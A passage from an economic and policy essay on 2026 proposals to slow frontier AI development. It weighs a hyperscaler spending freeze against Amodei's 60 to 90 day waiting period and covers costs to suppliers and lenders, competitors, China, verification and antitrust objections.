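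**Lenders** would be divided in a similar way. Hyperscalers would need to sell fewer bonds, which should please existing bondholders. Lenders to a finished data center would be less likely to lose its tenant, because other space would be scarce. Lenders to a half-built one would be in the worst position, as in the Larkfield example, because the tenant might no longer be allowed to fill it with chips.

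**Index funds** that hold the whole market own both the companies that buy AI hardware and the companies that supply it. Money that Microsoft does not pay to Nvidia stays in the portfolio, and the only real loss comes from good projects that nobody builds. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 might even gain, because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC would bear part of the suppliers' loss and are not in the index. The September figures fit this, with the S&P 500 down 0.5% on a day when chip shares fell 5.9%. But the value of a fund can still fall, because a dollar of lost profit can reduce a fast-growing chipmaker's market value by more than a dollar of extra cash adds to Microsoft's.

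Funds like these have a stronger interest in joint restraint than any single company does, and investors who held shares in several shale producers helped to hold those producers back. But asking for restraint now carries a legal risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to hold down output.

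### What signed contracts would take out of the saving

All these amounts shrink if the companies have already committed the money. Meta alone had nearly $700 billion in commitments under leases and other contracts in July 2026, according to EMARKETER. No published figure shows how much of the 2027 increase the five companies have already signed for, so the table covers several possible shares. The last column starts from Brill's estimate that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will be about −$200 billion in 2027, and it ignores lost sales.

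| Share of the $285 billion already committed | Spending avoided | Growth in capex over 2026 | Free cash flow in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $285 billion | 0% | +$85 billion |
| One quarter | $214 billion | 9% | +$14 billion |
| Half | $143 billion | 18% | −$57 billion |
| Three quarters | $71 billion | 27% | −$129 billion |

If the companies have committed more than about 30% of the increase, they would still burn cash after the freeze. It seems likely that they have, since buildings take years to complete and make up about a third of the spending. If they have signed for all of the buildings and half of the machines, two thirds of the increase is fixed and the freeze would save only $95 billion. A freeze agreed in early 2027 would therefore have most of its effect in 2028, and suppliers would have a year of protected revenue in which to argue against it.

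### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei asks for much less in his November 2026 proposal. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The federal law he outlines would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. It would let the government block dangerous releases and internal training runs. The provision closest to a limit on the pace of development is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a lab could not use it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

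The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei does not think models can yet build their successors without people, but expects they may soon be able to. Waiting gives people time to examine each model before its successor depends on it.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much several such steps would delay very advanced AI. The last column applies a 10% discount rate to a company whose entire profit is delayed by that much, so its figures are closer to upper bounds than forecasts.

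| Step | Estimated delay | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Under 0.1% |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | 0.7% |
| A 60–90 day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 3–4% |
| A 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | 9% |

The first three estimates are Lifland's medians, with wide uncertainty around them. The first is for dangerous capabilities, and the next two are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland says the first is probably a little too low. It is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold. The fourth, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is the delay to an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid self-improvement.

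Even 3–4% of a company worth $2.3 trillion is $60–90 billion, so the waiting period has a cost. But most of the hyperscalers' profit does not depend on AI that can replace white-collar workers, and if the wait applied to every company, none would face a penalty for slowing first.

### Why the data centers would stay busy

The waiting period limits one use of one model. The lab could still sell the new model to customers if it passed the safety tests. It could also use the model for safety research and keep using older models to improve the next generation. Amodei (2026) says in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing does not mean halting model training.

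Larsen and Dean's stronger proposal also leaves the chips running. They want labs to publish audited figures on how they use their compute and then move much of it out of capabilities research. They illustrate this with a hypothetical lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
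| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab sells 2.7 times as much computing as before, so its revenue rises unless the price falls by more than 63%. Microsoft and Amazon are both short of capacity in 2026, so a lab that did this alone could probably sell everything it had. If every lab did it in the same month, the extra supply would push prices down and might leave less reason to build the next data center.

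Pacing could therefore hurt suppliers even if no chip stands idle. Labs buy a lot of compute for research, and a lasting cap on research would remove one source of future orders, though a wait of 60 to 90 days would hardly do that. It is hard for investors to know which of these policies to expect. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want and supporters claim benefits it might not bring. Shareholders had to price in pacing in September despite the same ambiguity.

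### Competitors outside the agreement

A freeze by five companies would let other companies buy the chips the five stopped ordering. If those buyers took up 40% of the dropped orders, suppliers would lose $171 billion instead of $285 billion, and the industry would slow by much less than the five had cut back. In 2025, Google and Meta took over the sites Microsoft had abandoned, but Microsoft had not asked other companies to slow down with it.

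Some of the outsiders are American. In an article on Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that, leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk did endorse Amodei's proposal in September, but that required no sacrifice from him. Meta was not among the four large American model developers whose leaders spoke up for a slowdown that weekend.

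Supporters of slowing take the objection about China most seriously. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping altogether is that he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he responds to the objection to pacing by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chip exports and chip security to hold China back, and he welcomed the hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

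Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same American lead. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious.

The two positions depend on how long safety work will take, which cannot be inferred from share prices. Amodei's answer seems good enough for a wait of a few months. A spending freeze is harder to defend because it would last longer and leave Nvidia with chips to sell. Export controls stop Chinese companies from taking over the cancelled orders, but a supplier that had lost a quarter of its expected domestic sales would have a much stronger motive to lobby against those controls.

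### Checking that everyone complies

A freeze on capex is the easier promise to check, because listed companies publish their spending every quarter and auditors review the annual figures. The check would also need to include operating leases and rented chips, or companies could shift their spending to those.

Outsiders can't see which models a lab's researchers are using. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Larsen and Dean's audited figures would also help verify such promises, but an auditor would still have to judge whether a given experiment was capabilities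 or safety research, and labs would have an incentive to call it safety research.

Rivals' promises to slow AI investment would reassure shareholders more if outsiders could check them, because investors who could see that other companies were also waiting would have less reason to fear that their own was losing customers.

### Antitrust law

American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. A joint freeze on data center spending looks very much like such an agreement. The companies would gain partly by charging customers more for scarce computing, which is the harm the law exists to prevent. A company that slows alone breaks no rule, even if its rivals then independently choose to do the same.

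The first lawsuit came six days later, on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the public replies to Amodei's first essay amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

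Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work could begin without an exemption.

The government's first reaction was hostile. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said a company asking for regulations and an antitrust exemption together set off "all of my alarm bells". He suspected the rules would shield the leading companies from challengers, and stressed that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption, wider than the waiver in Amodei's essay.

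Other critics made similar points. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried a demand that the companies stop pretending they need to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel".

A law that imposed the waiting period would avoid most of this, because companies would not need an agreement with one another. It would also remove the reason for waiting only 14 days. But it would need the support of Congress and a president who has called the safety threats a hoax.

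### Who would resist, and what supporters answer

Ferguson suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it so that they work in its favor, and the title of the Patriot Post piece implies the same. Karpf makes a related charge. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Scientific American reported similar doubts about the earlier call for a pause, which came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares.

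Amodei's plan is part of his reply. He wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking legal protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. He can also point to steps Anthropic took before any law required them.

The waiting period does little to protect the leading labs from competition. It applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it delays those labs more than the ones behind them and gives the followers time to catch up. The capture argument applies better to the testing and auditing requirements, which a lab with billions in revenue can easily afford but a newcomer at the frontier might not.

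Suppliers have a simpler reason to resist a spending freeze, which has little to do with capture. Their losses would be large, immediate and easy to blame on one policy. Neoclouds, construction companies and the towns expecting their projects would also oppose it, and customers would dislike paying more for computing. The hyperscalers' shareholders would gain, though they might never be sure of it, and the public would benefit from accidents that did not happen. Amodei's smaller step takes so little from suppliers that they should resist it much less.

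Some who want AI to slow down think Anthropic's wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but after reading the November one he put the figure at 85. Even with six more generations of models, the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland thinks the experiment has some value as practice, but he wants the eventual wait to be longer than 90 days. Anthropic says it may lengthen its own wait, and will put off pretraining again if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.
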